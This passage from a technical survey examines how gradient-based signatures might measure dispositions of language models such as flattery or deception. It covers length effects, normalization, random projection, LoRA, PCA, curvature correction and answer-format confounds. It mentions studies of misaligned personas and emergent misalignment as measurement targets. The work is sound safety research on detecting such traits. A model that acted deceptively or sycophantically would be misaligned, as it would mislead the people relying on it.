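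The gain is smaller when gradients are used to choose training data. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples by comparing their gradients with those of a few examples of a target task. The average score on three benchmarks was 50.5 with Adam-adjusted gradients, 49.7 with raw gradients, 47.8 with only the sign of each gradient entry, and 46.0 with random selection.

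A signature is meant to describe how a model behaves now, so neither result shows that the adjustment would improve it. The adjustment also requires the optimizer's state, which developers seldom publish with the model. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have to make the adjustment before applying a random projection, because the adjustment is nonlinear in each entry and the projection mixes entries.

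Chang and colleagues use a simpler correction, with no running average of past gradients. They divide each gradient entry by the square root of its typical squared size during training, which keeps parameters whose gradients are always large from dominating. But two models with identical gradients would get different signatures if each used its own typical sizes, so comparing models requires using the same sizes for all of them.

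Researchers may leave such choices to software defaults without noticing. *Bergson* (2026) compares three attribution libraries. Only one offers optimizer normalization, and two offer cosine similarity between gradients.

### How the gradient grows with length

Write gₜ for the gradient from token t, and suppose every token's gradient has length 1. The squared length of the sum is

‖Σₜ gₜ‖² = Σₜ ‖gₜ‖² + Σₜ≠ᵤ gₜ · gᵤ

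The first term is T. If the token gradients are independent and average to zero, the products in the second term cancel on average. The sum then has length √T and the average has length 1/√T. If the token gradients all point the same way, every product is 1, so the sum has length T and the average has length 1.

Real token gradients are presumably partly aligned. Suppose each of T token gradients has unit length, with a tenth of its squared length in a fixed component shared by all tokens and the rest independent. The squared length of their sum is then 0.1T² + 0.9T on average. Token gradients also differ in size. In the extreme case, the whole gradient comes from a single token to which the model assigned low probability.

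| Token gradients | Sum, 4 tokens | Sum, 100 tokens | Average, 4 tokens | Average, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Same direction | 4 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| One tenth shared | 2.3 | 33 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| One surprising token | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Summing therefore tends to favour long responses, while averaging tends to favour short ones. In the third row, the common direction's share of the summed gradient's squared norm also grows with response length, from 31% at 4 tokens to 92% at 100.

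When every model receives the same response and splits it into the same tokens, length alone cannot make one model look different from another. But when a researcher pools probes, length determines which ones dominate the result. If the flattering replies in a contrast are longer than the candid ones, the difference between their gradients partly reflects length. If the gradients of long responses share a strong direction, that direction can hide smaller differences related to the trait.

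### What LESS and later studies found

Xia and colleagues averaged the loss over tokens and found that the gradient's norm fell as completions grew longer, in every dataset they plotted. The norm of the Adam-adjusted gradient fell too. When they ranked examples by the inner product of gradients, which depends on norms, they got very short examples and poor results. Cosine similarity worked better:

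| Benchmark | Random: length, score | Inner product: length, score | Cosine: length, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 105, 46.5 | 11, 47.3 | 15, 50.2 |
| TydiQA | 105, 52.7 | 20, 52.3 | 44, 56.2 |
| BBH | 105, 38.9 | 19, 37.4 | 101, 41.5 |

Lengths are the average number of tokens per selected example. On two of the three benchmarks, selecting by inner product did worse than random selection. Selecting by cosine similarity still produced short examples for MMLU, but MMLU's answers are single letters, so similar examples would be short anyway.

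To explain the falling norm, Xia and colleagues suggest a model in which each token's gradient is a direction shared by the whole sequence plus independent noise, so averaging over more tokens removes more of the noise. They doubt that the noise is fully independent, because the tokens of a text are related in meaning. Chang and colleagues summed the loss and found the opposite trend, with larger gradients for longer web passages than for single sentences. Both trends could be explained if the gradients of tokens in the same text are partly shared.

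Later results differ on whether gradient methods favour shorter or longer texts, even when the methods use cosine similarity. In *TRIM* (2025), examples that LESS selected for a mathematics benchmark averaged 323 tokens, against 446 for TRIM's own method. In *Spokes* (2026), a diverse set of texts selected using gradients averaged 1,482 tokens, against 1,230 for random selection. The gradient-based selection used at most the first 768 tokens of each text, so the extra length may come from the kind of text it selected.

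The shared direction helps explain why cosine similarity does not remove the effect of length. In the one-tenth-shared case, gradients from two 4-token responses have a cosine similarity of about 0.31, and gradients from two 100-token responses about 0.92. The similarity is higher for the longer pair because the independent parts of the gradients average out over more tokens, not because the responses are more closely related.

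In *DeGMatch*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) found a shared direction of this kind in long mathematical reasoning. They cut the same responses to different lengths and measured how much of the squared gradient lay along the average gradient of the whole set. The share was 3% at 256 tokens, 17% at 1,024 and 42% at 4,096. If each token contributed the same small shared component, the share would have risen from 3% to about 11% and then 33%, so the actual growth was somewhat faster. Ordinary instruction-tuning replies, with a median of 33 tokens, had a share of only 1.6%. The problem should therefore be smaller for short probes, but length isn't the only cause, since short mathematical solutions reached 10%.

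Lee and colleagues then ran a control that researchers could adapt for dispositions. They ranked 30,000 reasoning examples by how closely their gradients matched those of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. They then replaced the AIME problems with examples from outside the relevant set that matched them only in length and loss. The two rankings correlated at 0.86, so most of the original ranking did not depend on AIME. The cosine-based scores also rose with length (correlation 0.72). Training on the longest examples gave a higher average over eight mathematics benchmarks (58.7) than training on those selected by LESS (57.0).

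Cosine similarity can also favour short texts. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) searched for the training sentences behind facts that small models had learned. Among the ten highest-ranked sentences for each fact, 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The paper attributes this to scaling gradients to unit length, which raises the weight of a single mention in a very short text. Whether cosine similarity favours long or short texts probably depends on the reference, because a long reasoning trace resembles other long traces, and a fragment that is mostly a name resembles a query about that name.

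### What each normalization removes

| Normalization | Keeps | Discards |
|---|---|---|
| Unit length, whole vector | Direction, including the relative sizes of layers | Overall size |
| Unit length, each layer | Direction within each layer | Relative sizes of layers |
| Subtracting the mean over probes | Differences between probes | Whatever the probes have in common |
| Whitening by curvature | All directions, with new weights | The dominance of steep directions |

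Scaling the whole gradient vector to unit length stops examples with unusually large gradients from dominating every comparison. When Chang and colleagues searched 19.6 million sentences for those that stated a given fact, an earlier method, TRAK, almost never ranked a correct sentence near the top. They name its lack of unit scaling as one reason. Unit scaling does more harm when measuring dispositions, because in the three-token example the gradients of a model that nearly always flatters and one that seldom does point in the same direction.

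Scaling each layer separately prevents a few layers with large gradients from dominating the result, but it gives noise in layers with small gradients equal weight. Suppose two models' gradients each have length 10 in one layer, with cosine similarity 0.9, and length 0.1 in another, with cosine similarity 0. The cosine similarity over the whole vector is 0.90, but it drops to 0.45 when each layer is scaled separately.

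Subtracting the mean gradient over probes removes what the probes have in common, which could include the trait. If every response is flattering, the mean gradient may be the best estimate of how the model would have to change to flatter more. Lee and colleagues took their mean from the pool of candidates rather than from the target references. A researcher could similarly estimate the mean on neutral responses.

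Alternatively, for each probe, the researcher can subtract the models' mean gradient from each model's gradient. At the output layer, if the models have the same hidden state, this cancels the −1 at the response's token and leaves only differences in their probabilities. In the three-token example, the flatterer's cosine similarities with the other two models become −0.69 and −0.84, while those two have a similarity of 0.19 with each other. If the researcher instead scales the gradients to unit length before subtracting, the flatterer and one of the non-flatterers remain identical.

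Mean subtraction may also be too weak. In Lee and colleagues' control, it left the correlation between the two rankings at 0.87. After they also removed the 50 directions in which the gradients varied most, the correlation fell to 0.28. Removing 50 random directions had almost no effect. The strongest removed direction correlated with the gradient's norm at 0.86, and the next correlated with length at 0.66. Adjusting for length, loss and norm reduced the correlation between rankings only to between 0.70 and 0.79, so the removed directions contained more than those three quantities. Removing them is risky when measuring dispositions, because a trait that strongly affects the gradients could be removed too.

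Whitening shrinks a gradient's components along directions where the loss curves sharply, rather than removing them. Sindlinger and colleagues derive it from the standard formula for the influence of one text on another, gᵀH⁻¹g′, where H is the curvature of the training loss. This equals the ordinary inner product of H^(−1/2)g and H^(−1/2)g′, so whitening applies half of the correction to each gradient. They compared three methods on models trained with and without particular kinds of sentences, and the method without a curvature correction was consistently the weakest at finding the relevant sentences.

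Comparing a gradient with a known trait direction requires the full inverse of the curvature, whereas whitening divides only by its square root. In the earlier example with curvatures of 100 and 1, the gradient's cosine similarity with the trait was 0.20. Whitening divides the two components by 10 and 1, which raises the similarity to 0.77. The full inverse divides them by 100 and 1, which recovers the trait direction exactly.

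The result also depends on which gradients the researcher uses to estimate the curvature. Chang and colleagues mixed in gradients from their test questions to reduce the influence of the template that all the questions shared. With a set of flattering probes, the same step could reduce the influence of flattery.

### Averaging cosines over tokens

Averaging the cosine similarities between each token's gradient and a trait direction, which a researcher might do to avoid the effects of response length, discards the sizes of the token gradients. Suppose one token has a gradient with norm 0.9 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the trait direction, while nine tokens that the model predicts confidently each have a gradient with norm 0.01 and a similarity of −0.1. The summed gradient has a component of 0.71 along the trait direction, but the average cosine similarity is negative, at −0.01.

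Normalization can affect the test of whether a gradient pushes towards a trait. The derivative of the loss along the trait direction is a sum of inner products, whereas Grant and colleagues reported average cosines. The two measures agreed in their experiments, but they can differ in sign.

The experiments with the negative log-odds showed that weak tokens can still be informative. But Yu and colleagues also found that when scores were averaged over a whole document, the many irrelevant tokens obscured the few informative ones. Averaging cosines gives more weight to all weak tokens, including those whose gradients are mostly rounding error.

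### What a study should report

A study should report the norm and direction of each signature separately. A cosine similarity of 0.95 between two models' signatures doesn't show whether the response is a hundred times more surprising to one model than to the other. If the study reports only an inner product, a large value could come from similar directions or from one very long vector. To make the norms comparable, the study also has to state whether it summed or averaged the loss, which tokens it counted, what numerical precision and loss scaling it used, and whether it adjusted for the optimizer. It should list the normalizations in the order it applied them.

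It should also report how well a classifier separates flattering models from candid ones using the loss alone, because gradient signatures are useful only if they improve on that baseline.

The baseline should use the loss on each token as well as the average, because the average also depends on the form of the text. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that the average log-probability rose with the length of the response. Yet methods that selected responses by this average chose shorter ones, about 9,800 tokens, compared with 15,400 for the ones they rejected. The paper attributes this to the length of individual reasoning steps, which affected the average more than response length did.

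A study could adapt Lee and colleagues' control by replacing the flattering responses with neutral ones of similar length and loss. If the neutral responses sort the models the same way, the signature isn't specific to flattery.

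## What is lost when gradients are compressed

A gradient has one entry per parameter, so a collection of gradients quickly becomes too large to store. Ran and colleagues estimate that 10,000 gradients of a seven-billion-parameter model would fill about 140 terabytes at 16-bit precision. A study with 50 models and 200 probes would produce that many, so researchers compress each gradient as they compute it and discard the original. If the compression removes the part that reflects a disposition, later analysis cannot recover it.

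### Random projection

A random projection multiplies the gradient g, with d entries, by a random matrix P with k rows and d columns. Suppose the entries of P are independent, with mean zero and variance 1/k. Then PᵀP equals the identity matrix on average, and so

(Pg) · (Pg′) = gᵀPᵀPg′

equals g · g′ on average. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma limits how far a single draw of P is likely to stray from that average. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, give it in this form: a length k proportional to log(n)/ε² is enough to keep all distances among n vectors within a factor of 1 ± ε, with high probability. The original dimension d does not appear, which is why billions of numbers can shrink to a few thousand. Accuracy is expensive, though, because halving ε takes four times the length.

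For a cosine similarity with true value c, the typical error is about (1 − c²)/√k if the entries of P are Gaussian.

| True cosine | Error at k = 1,024 | Error at k = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.031 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| 0.95 | 0.003 | 0.0008 |

Two checkpoints of one model may well have gradients with a cosine near 0.95 on the same response, and 1,024 numbers per gradient are more than enough to distinguish 0.95 from 0.93. Comparing a gradient with a trait direction is much harder because those cosines are tiny. Projecting to 1,024 numbers would typically add an error more than twice as large as the cosine of 0.0122 that Grant and colleagues measured for the "evil" persona. Reducing the error to a tenth of that cosine would take about 670,000 numbers per gradient.

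The worst error also grows with the number of comparisons. Ten thousand gradients form about 50 million pairs. Even if the gradients were all unrelated, the largest cosine after projection would be about 0.18 at k = 1,024 and 0.04 at k = 16,384. A search for the most similar pair would then return one that looks similar only because of projection error.

### Why repetition does not help

Every model in a comparison needs the same P, since two signatures made with different matrices have unrelated coordinates. But with P fixed, the error is fixed too. For vectors u and v it is

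uᵀEv, where E = PᵀP − I

and nothing in this expression changes when the researcher runs the measurement again.

Averaging over probes doesn't remove this error either. Suppose the gradients from 100 flattering probes share a unit component u, plus noise that differs from probe to probe. Let v be a unit trait direction orthogonal to u, so the correct inner product is 0. If uᵀEv is 0.04, averaging reduces the noise but leaves the 0.04. A confidence interval computed over the probes would narrow around 0.04 instead of 0.

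If every model's gradient contains the same amount of u, all the readings shift by 0.04 and the ranking of the models stays the same. The ranking becomes less reliable when models differ in u, for instance because u reflects their lineage or how improbable one odd word is under each model. Models with more of u would then appear to have more of the trait.

Drawing several projection matrices reduces the error. Averaging over ten independent projections to 1,024 numbers gives a typical error of 0.01, the same as one projection to 10,240 numbers. The researcher has to apply all ten before discarding the gradient, or compute the gradient again. Hu and colleagues used five independent draws for each experiment.

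In *FLORA*, Hao, Cao and Mou (2024) trained a small image classifier with gradients compressed by either one fixed random matrix or a new one at each step. Training with new matrices performed clearly better than training with the fixed one, and came close to training with uncompressed gradients. A fixed matrix loses the same directions at every step, but these losses average out when the matrix changes.

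### Cheaper projections

A dense projection matrix is far larger than the gradient. For a model with seven billion parameters and k = 1,024, it has about seven trillion entries. *Traceprop* (2026) puts the size of the matrix for a one-billion-parameter model at tens of gigabytes, even when two thirds of the entries are zero.

CountSketch, which Ran and colleagues use, needs no stored matrix. It assigns each entry of the gradient to one of k buckets at random, multiplies it by a random sign, and adds up each bucket. Inner products are again correct on average, with about the same mean squared error as a dense projection, but the errors can be rarer and larger. If two gradients each have a single nonzero entry, in different positions, their projected cosine is exactly 0 unless both entries land in the same bucket, which happens with probability 1/k and makes the cosine 1 or −1. Gradients dominated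 by a few entries, such as those of a rare word in the response, are closest to this case.

The usual choice for language models is a two-sided projection, which *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) introduced as LoGRA. Since a layer's gradient is a sum of products of errors and inputs, two small matrices can shorten the errors and the inputs separately before they are multiplied, so the full gradient never has to be computed. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer and a 32 by 32 result, the two matrices have a total of about 262,000 entries, compared with 17 billion for a dense projection that produces the same number of values.

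This saving makes the measured cosines less accurate. For one token, the cosine between two gradients is the cosine between the backpropagated errors times the cosine between the inputs. Each of these is now estimated from only 32 numbers, with a typical estimation error of 0.18. If both true cosines are zero, the product is off by about 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.031, as with a dense projection to 1,024 numbers. If the inputs are identical and only the backpropagated errors differ, the product is off by the full 0.18. Gradients from different checkpoints on the same response are closer to this second case. Each weight matrix can have its own projections, so the estimation errors partly cancel over the network. Over 28 matrices with gradients of equal size, the typical estimation error falls from 0.18 to 0.03.

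*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses further by approximating each projected matrix as the product of one column and one row. This rank-1 approximation reduces a 32 by 32 matrix from 1,024 numbers to 64. It kept 30% to 39% of the projected gradient's squared length in GPT-2 small and the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3, and 55% to 74% in Apertus-70B. Unlike a random projection, which distorts everything a little, it removes the weaker parts completely. Suppose an unusual word contributes a gradient of length 3, the token where the model starts to flatter contributes one of length 2, and the two tokens' inputs are unrelated, as are their errors. The rank-1 approximation keeps the unusual word's gradient, which is 69% of the total squared length, and discards the gradient from the flattery.

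Li and colleagues tested how compressing gradients affects data attribution by retraining GPT-2 small on 100 random halves of its training data and measuring the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in its loss. The correlation was 0.35 when they stored large projected matrices whole. Storing only rank-1 factors of matrices of that size lowered the correlation to 0.21 and cut storage from 2,298 to 17 gibibytes. Storing small projected matrices whole took 36 gibibytes and gave a correlation of only 0.14.

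| Compression of a 4,096 by 4,096 layer | Numbers kept | What it does to the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8 million | Nothing |
| Dense random projection | 1,024 | Small errors everywhere |
| CountSketch | 1,024 | Small errors, or rare large ones |
| Two-sided projection | 1,024 | Larger errors when inputs or errors match |
| Two-sided projection and rank-1 factors | 64 | Also removes the weaker parts |
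| Fresh LoRA adapter of rank 8 | 32,768 | Blurs the inputs and keeps the errors |

A mean gradient has to be subtracted before the gradients are reduced to rank-1 factors, because the rank-1 approximation of a difference is generally not the difference of the two rank-1 approximations. With a random projection, the subtraction can come before or after, because the projection is linear.

Researchers can also leave out layers. Ran and colleagues keep only the output layer, whose gradient had up to 27.8 times the squared length of an average internal layer's in a 32-billion-parameter model. Sweeney's *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) fits statistics of the output-layer gradients for a whole task into 16 kilobytes. Sweeney also proves that two tasks can have identical hidden states but need unrelated updates to this layer, so the gradient can contain information that the activations don't. But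 comparing these gradients requires a shared vocabulary, and a large gradient isn't necessarily informative, because the wording of the response affects the output layer most directly.

### LoRA adapters are projections

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the resources needed to fine-tune a model by freezing each weight matrix W and training a small addition BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer at rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. Researchers often take gradients with respect to A and B because they have far fewer entries than W, but this already compresses the gradient.

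The layer computes y = (W + BA)x. Let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to y, so that the gradient for the full matrix is G = δxᵀ. A small change in B changes y by (dB)Ax, and a small change in A changes it by B(dA)x. The two gradients are therefore

∂L/∂B = δ(Ax)ᵀ = GAᵀ
∂L/∂A = Bᵀδxᵀ = BᵀG

Summing over tokens gives the same result. B normally starts at zero, so that the adapter initially changes nothing, and A starts with random numbers. The gradient for A in a fresh adapter is therefore zero, and the gradient for B is the full gradient times a random matrix. Hao and colleagues use these formulas to argue that LoRA training approximates training with randomly projected gradients.

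This projection keeps the errors δ in full and reduces each input from 4,096 numbers to eight. When two one-token gradients have unrelated errors, projection leaves their cosine at zero. If the errors are identical and the inputs are unrelated, projection typically changes the cosine by 1/√8, or 0.35, before any averaging over layers.

*LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) describes the resulting update as the true gradient G plus a noise term, G(AᵀA − I). At rank 8, if A is scaled so that AᵀA averages to the identity, mapping a single input back to 4,096 dimensions gives noise about 23 times as long as the input. An adapter's gradient can therefore be nearly useless for reconstructing the direction of the full gradient and still be good enough for comparing models. According to the same paper, a common way of initializing A, called Kaiming-uniform, makes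 the noise almost cancel the gradient. This happens because the entries of A are so small that AᵀA averages to a small fraction of the identity. Scaling a signature to length one corrects for this shrinkage, so the problem is less serious for signatures.

A more serious problem arises if software draws a new A for each model, because the signatures then aren't comparable. Trained adapters cause a similar problem, since each model has its own A after training. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) shows that the gradient for B is still a projection of the full gradient at every step of training, but the projection depends on A. It seems safest to merge any trained adapter into the model's weights and attach the same fresh adapter to every model.

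There is also no reason to expect a random A to favour the directions that matter. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) notes that compression quality depends on whether AᵀA preserves the dominant directions of the update, and therefore aligns the adapter with gradients collected during training. But the dominant directions may be the wrong ones to favour when measuring a disposition.

### How principal components can discard a disposition

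Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of gradients varies most and keeps only each gradient's coordinates along them. No other linear compression to the same number of coordinates reconstructs the gradients with a smaller mean squared error. But the largest variation in the researcher's sample could easily come from the length and format of the responses.

Suppose each signature has three independent coordinates. The first reflects response length and has a variance of 90. The second reflects format and has a variance of 9. The third is about +1 for flattering models and −1 for candid ones, with noise of standard deviation 0.2, so it has a variance of 1.04 and separates the two groups almost perfectly. Keeping only the first two principal components preserves 99% of the variance but discards the third coordinate, which lowers the AUC for flattery from nearly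 1 to 0.5.

A random projection would have kept the third coordinate, with some contamination from the others. The length coordinate has a standard deviation of 9.5, and at k = 1,024 about 3% of it would leak into a measurement along the flattery direction. With a signal of 1, the resulting error would be 0.3 at k = 1,024 and 0.07 at k = 16,384, so flattery would still be measurable.

The variances in this example are invented, but their ordering is plausible, given how strongly norm and length shaped the leading directions in Lee and colleagues' data. The variance of real gradients is spread across more directions than in the example. Li and colleagues found that the top 10% of directions held 36% to 49% of the variance in GPT-2 small and OLMo 3, and that the weaker half held 17% to 28%.

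If the researcher gives every model the same responses and analyses each probe separately, length and format no longer vary, but lineage still does and could dominate the leading components in the same way. The share of variance that a compression preserves is therefore a poor measure of its quality here. A better measure would be how much of the difference between known flattering and known candid models it preserves, tested on models not used to choose the components.

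### Projection and inverse curvature

All this concerns plain inner products. Correcting a gradient for the distortion by the Fisher matrix F requires an inverse, as does the influence score gᵀF⁻¹g′. After projection this score becomes

(Pg)ᵀ(PFPᵀ)⁻¹(Pg′)

The projection changes the matrix that the formula inverts, and the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma doesn't cover that change. For example, suppose F has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, g and g′ are both the unit vector along the flat direction, and P adds the two coordinates into a single number. The inner product g · g′ is 1 before and after projection. The influence score is also 1 before projection, but it falls to about 0.01 afterwards, because PFPᵀ is 101, which includes the curvature of the steep direction.

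Hu and colleagues work out when the projected score can be trusted. Their main results assume that both gradients lie in the range of F, meaning that each is a combination of directions in which F has some curvature. The gradients used to estimate F satisfy this assumption.

- Without regularization, the score survives exactly if P does not collapse any direction in the range of F. The projection must then be at least as long as the rank of F, which for a large model is roughly the number of examples used to estimate F. With a shorter projection, no guarantee on the relative error is possible.
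- With regularization, which adds a constant λ to every curvature before inverting, the required length is proportional to the effective dimension divided by ε². The effective dimension is the sum of c/(c + λ) over the curvatures c. For curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 and λ = 1 it is 1.5, although the rank is 3.
- With a two-sided projection, each side must meet such a condition separately, so the total length grows with 1/ε⁴.

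A gradient from unseen text may have a part outside the range of F. That part doesn't affect the true score, but it adds an error to the projected score that shrinks as 1/√k. Gradients on fixed responses are likely to have such a part when F is computed from the model's own text.

The guarantee with regularization is also weakest for gradients in flat directions, where it may be needed most to measure a disposition. Its error bound is ε times a quantity computed with the unregularized inverse, which is huge in those directions. For a unit gradient along a direction with curvature 0.01, with λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 10, while the score itself is only 0.99. Chen and colleagues' subliminal traits lay partly in flat directions. Hu and colleagues acknowledge a related open question: the regularized score can leave out these directions, but other work suggests that they may matter for predicting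 what happens when a training example is actually removed.

Their experiments used three small image classifiers with 5,000 training examples each. Errors began to fall once the projection was about as long as the effective dimension, and good attribution required a projection 10 to 100 times that length. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. With a curvature correction and no rank-1 step, their correlation with retraining rose from 0.14 to 0.21 and then 0.31 as the projection of GPT-2's largest layers grew from 2,304 numbers to 9,216 and then 36,864.

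### The SimpleLoRIF ablation

Projection length seems to matter much less without the curvature correction. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) removed this correction from LoRIF to make the faster SimpleLoRIF, then tested which other savings were acceptable. They took gradients on the answers to mathematics problems, compressed them and scaled them to length one. They scored each test problem by its cosine similarity to the nearest training problem. The AUC measured how well this score identified the problems that a model answered correctly only after training.

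Changing the projection size had little effect on the AUC. Using a smaller model to compute the gradients reduced quality too much, and cutting off long texts worked but seemed risky for longer documents. The number of layers mattered more. Gradients from the top two transformer blocks gave an AUC of 0.65 and those from the top four gave 0.684, while using six or eight blocks added little. Reddy and colleagues chose four blocks, 32 by 32 projections and rank-1 factors, which cut computing time by about 92%.

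These settings may not suit measuring dispositions. The ablation compared different texts on one model. A problem's nearest neighbour probably shares its topic and notation, so their gradients should have a high cosine, which random projection preserves well. Two models' gradients on the same response may differ by much less than one model's gradients on two mathematics problems, especially after the researcher subtracts what the models' gradients have in common. An AUC of 0.684 is also far from perfect, and if something other than compression limits it, a cruder projection would lower it only slightly.

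The result on layers is even less likely to carry over. It shows which layers' gradients help predict a gain in mathematical ability, but a tendency to flatter or deceive could depend on parameters further down. Reddy and colleagues chose the blocks to save computing resources, not for their relevance to safety. The compressed gradients still carried some safety-related signal in their experiments on emergent misalignment, but those experiments don't show how much a longer projection or deeper layers would have added. Measuring this would require models with known amounts of a trait, several independent draws of P at each length, and a separate AUC for each group of layers.

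## Experiments on wording, answer format and tokenization

The gradient on a fixed response depends directly on the response's wording, format and tokenization. The formulas show that these features matter, but not how much. Several experiments have estimated the size of their effect by changing a text's form while keeping its content, or the reverse. Nearly all of them compare texts within one model, so they are more useful for writing probes than for learning how models differ.

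### Answer format and task

In ordinary datasets, form and content usually go together. Benchmarks of factual knowledge tend to be multiple choice, for example, so gradients would group them in the same way whether they reflected knowledge or format. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* by rewriting the same questions in different formats. They used TriviaQA (general knowledge), SQuAD (reading comprehension), GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science) and CRUXEval (predicting the output of code). They put each benchmark into seven answer formats, which they grouped into three classes.

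| Class | Formats | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Binary judgment | True/False, Yes/No | True |
| Choice of four | A–D, 1–4, W–Z, a–d | B |
| Structured text | JSON | {"answer": "Paris"} |

They took 64 examples from each of the 35 resulting datasets and, for each one, computed the gradient of the average loss on the answer tokens. They left out the embedding and output matrices and compressed the rest of each gradient to 16,384 numbers with CountSketch. They measured the similarity between two datasets as the mean cosine over all 4,096 pairs of examples, corrected for noise.

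The experiment covered eight models from four families, with one to 13 billion parameters. Pairs of datasets from different benchmarks but in the same class of format had a corrected cosine near 0.4, while pairs from the same benchmark but in different classes had one near 0.0. By this measure, mathematics problems answered with a letter resembled trivia questions answered with a letter, but not the same problems answered with True or False.

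The correction, called disattenuation, goes back to Charles Spearman's work on correlations in 1904. It is needed because noise in individual gradients lowers every cosine, and some datasets are noisier than others. Scale each gradient to length one and write it, for an example from dataset A, as

g = √c(A) · μ(A) + √(1 − c(A)) · η

Here μ(A) is a direction of length one that all examples in A share, and η is noise that averages to zero and is independent from one example to the next. Two examples from A then have an expected cosine of c(A), because only their shared parts survive the averaging. For an example from A and one from B, the expected cosine is

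√(c(A) · c(B)) × cos(μ(A), μ(B))

A researcher can measure c(A) and c(B) within each dataset, then divide the measured cosine between the datasets by the square root of c(A) × c(B). If c(A) is 0.25 and c(B) is 0.16, for instance, two datasets with identical shared directions would have a measured cosine of only 0.20. A measured cosine of 0.08 would then correspond to a corrected one of 0.40.

In this calculation, "noise" includes whatever is specific to a single question, so the result concerns what the examples in a dataset have in common. A gradient could still contain plenty of information about its own question. The result is relevant to signatures because a signature averaged over many flattering probes also consists mainly of what those probes have in common.

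Kim and colleagues used the 280 pairs of datasets that share neither a benchmark nor a class of format to measure how much corrected cosines vary around zero when datasets are unrelated. These cosines had a mean of −0.001, a standard deviation of 0.008 and a maximum of 0.03, so the researchers treated any value within 0.02 of zero as no alignment. The results also rule out an artefact from the direction that Lee and colleagues had found to be common to the gradients of long mathematical solutions, because such a direction would have raised the cosines of unrelated pairs too.

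Kim and colleagues repeated the measurement at ten checkpoints of OLMo's pretraining, from one billion to four trillion tokens, at ten checkpoints of Pythia, and after each stage of OLMo's post-training. Similarity within a class of format was higher than similarity within a benchmark in every case.

The cause of the similarity is less clear. Kim and colleagues excluded the embedding and output matrices so that shared answer tokens could not produce it, but because of the network's shortcut connections, two answers of "A" could still produce similar gradients in lower layers. The figure of 0.4 also covers comparisons between formats such as A–D and 1–4, whose answers are different tokens, and this is better evidence that shared tokens don't fully explain the similarity. Changing the answer format also changes the prompt, because a multiple-choice prompt has to list its options, and the experiment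 doesn't separate the two effects. JSON was the only structured format tested, and free prose was not tested.

### LESS and its preferred formats

Xia and colleagues argued that LESS, their method for selecting training data by gradient similarity, "goes beyond surface form cues". One of their examples was a Bengali question whose answer has to be found in a passage. Selecting by word frequency or by hidden states returned other Bengali texts from unrelated tasks, such as detecting hate speech. LESS returned an English question that also had to be answered from a passage. So texts in different languages can have similar gradients. But the English example matched the Bengali one in both answer format and reasoning, so it is unclear which of the two led to its selection.

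Kim and colleagues examined the 13,533 examples that LESS had selected for each of three target benchmarks. They sorted the examples by answer format, using rules that agreed with hand labels in 27 of 30 cases. Among the examples selected for each benchmark, the benchmark's own format was the most over-represented.

| Target | Its format | Share of the pool | Over-representation | Implied share of the selection |
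|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | 3% |
| BBH | Chain of thought | 3.2% | 2.4 times | 8% |
| TydiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | 48% |

The figure for BBH depends on how the examples are labeled. The labeling rules classified only 6% of the examples from a chain-of-thought dataset as chains of thought. When Kim and colleagues counted the whole dataset as chains of thought, the over-representation fell to 1.7 times, still the highest for BBH.

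The last column multiplies the two before it to give each kind of answer's share of the selection. Letters made up only about 3% of the selection for MMLU, even after a 3.7-fold increase, because they were so rare in the pool. Long answers fell to a fifth of their share of the pool, so most of the selection must have been short answers of other kinds. The preference for MMLU therefore looks like one for brief answers at least as much as for letters.

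LESS can still be useful for choosing training data, because examples in the right format often raise benchmark scores, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. But the result is evidence against treating high gradient similarity as a sign of shared skill or meaning, which is how a researcher would want to interpret a signature.

### Refusals in prose, letters and JSON

A refusal can be the sentence "I can't help with that", the option "B", or a JSON object with a field set to "refuse". If Kim and colleagues' result carries over, two refusals in different formats may have less similar gradients than a refusal and a compliance in the same format. This is most likely to mislead a study that tests different dispositions with different kinds of probe. If the honesty probes are multiple choice and the flattery probes use written replies, signatures that seem to separate honesty from flattery may only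 reflect the difference in answer format.

The experiment doesn't establish this, because it varied question-answering tasks rather than dispositions. Tasks are broad subject areas, whereas refusing and complying are competing answers to the same prompt and can have very different gradients. If a model divides all its probability between "A" (refuse), with probability p, and "B" (comply), the error vector at the output layer is (−(1 − p), 1 − p) when the fixed response is "A" and (p, −p) when it is "B". These vectors point in exactly opposite directions even though the format is the same. The format could still dominate the average gradient if researchers average over many prompts and vary which letter stands for refusal, because the opposing parts then cancel and the shared parts remain. Researchers routinely average gradients this way, but nobody appears to have run the comparison for refusals.

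Results are more favourable for longer texts. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi et al., 2026) compared the gradients of 1,000 web documents with those of altered versions. The alterations were translating the document into Chinese, French or German, capitalizing every other character, replacing 5% of the characters, or deleting 5% of the words. The baseline was the cosine similarity between the gradients of unrelated English documents. In small models, some altered versions had gradients no closer to the original's than an unrelated document's would be, because language and capitalization dominated the gradient. In more capable models, the altered versions were consistently closer than the baseline. The AUC for telling altered versions from unrelated documents was near 0.5 early in training and then rose, sooner in larger models.

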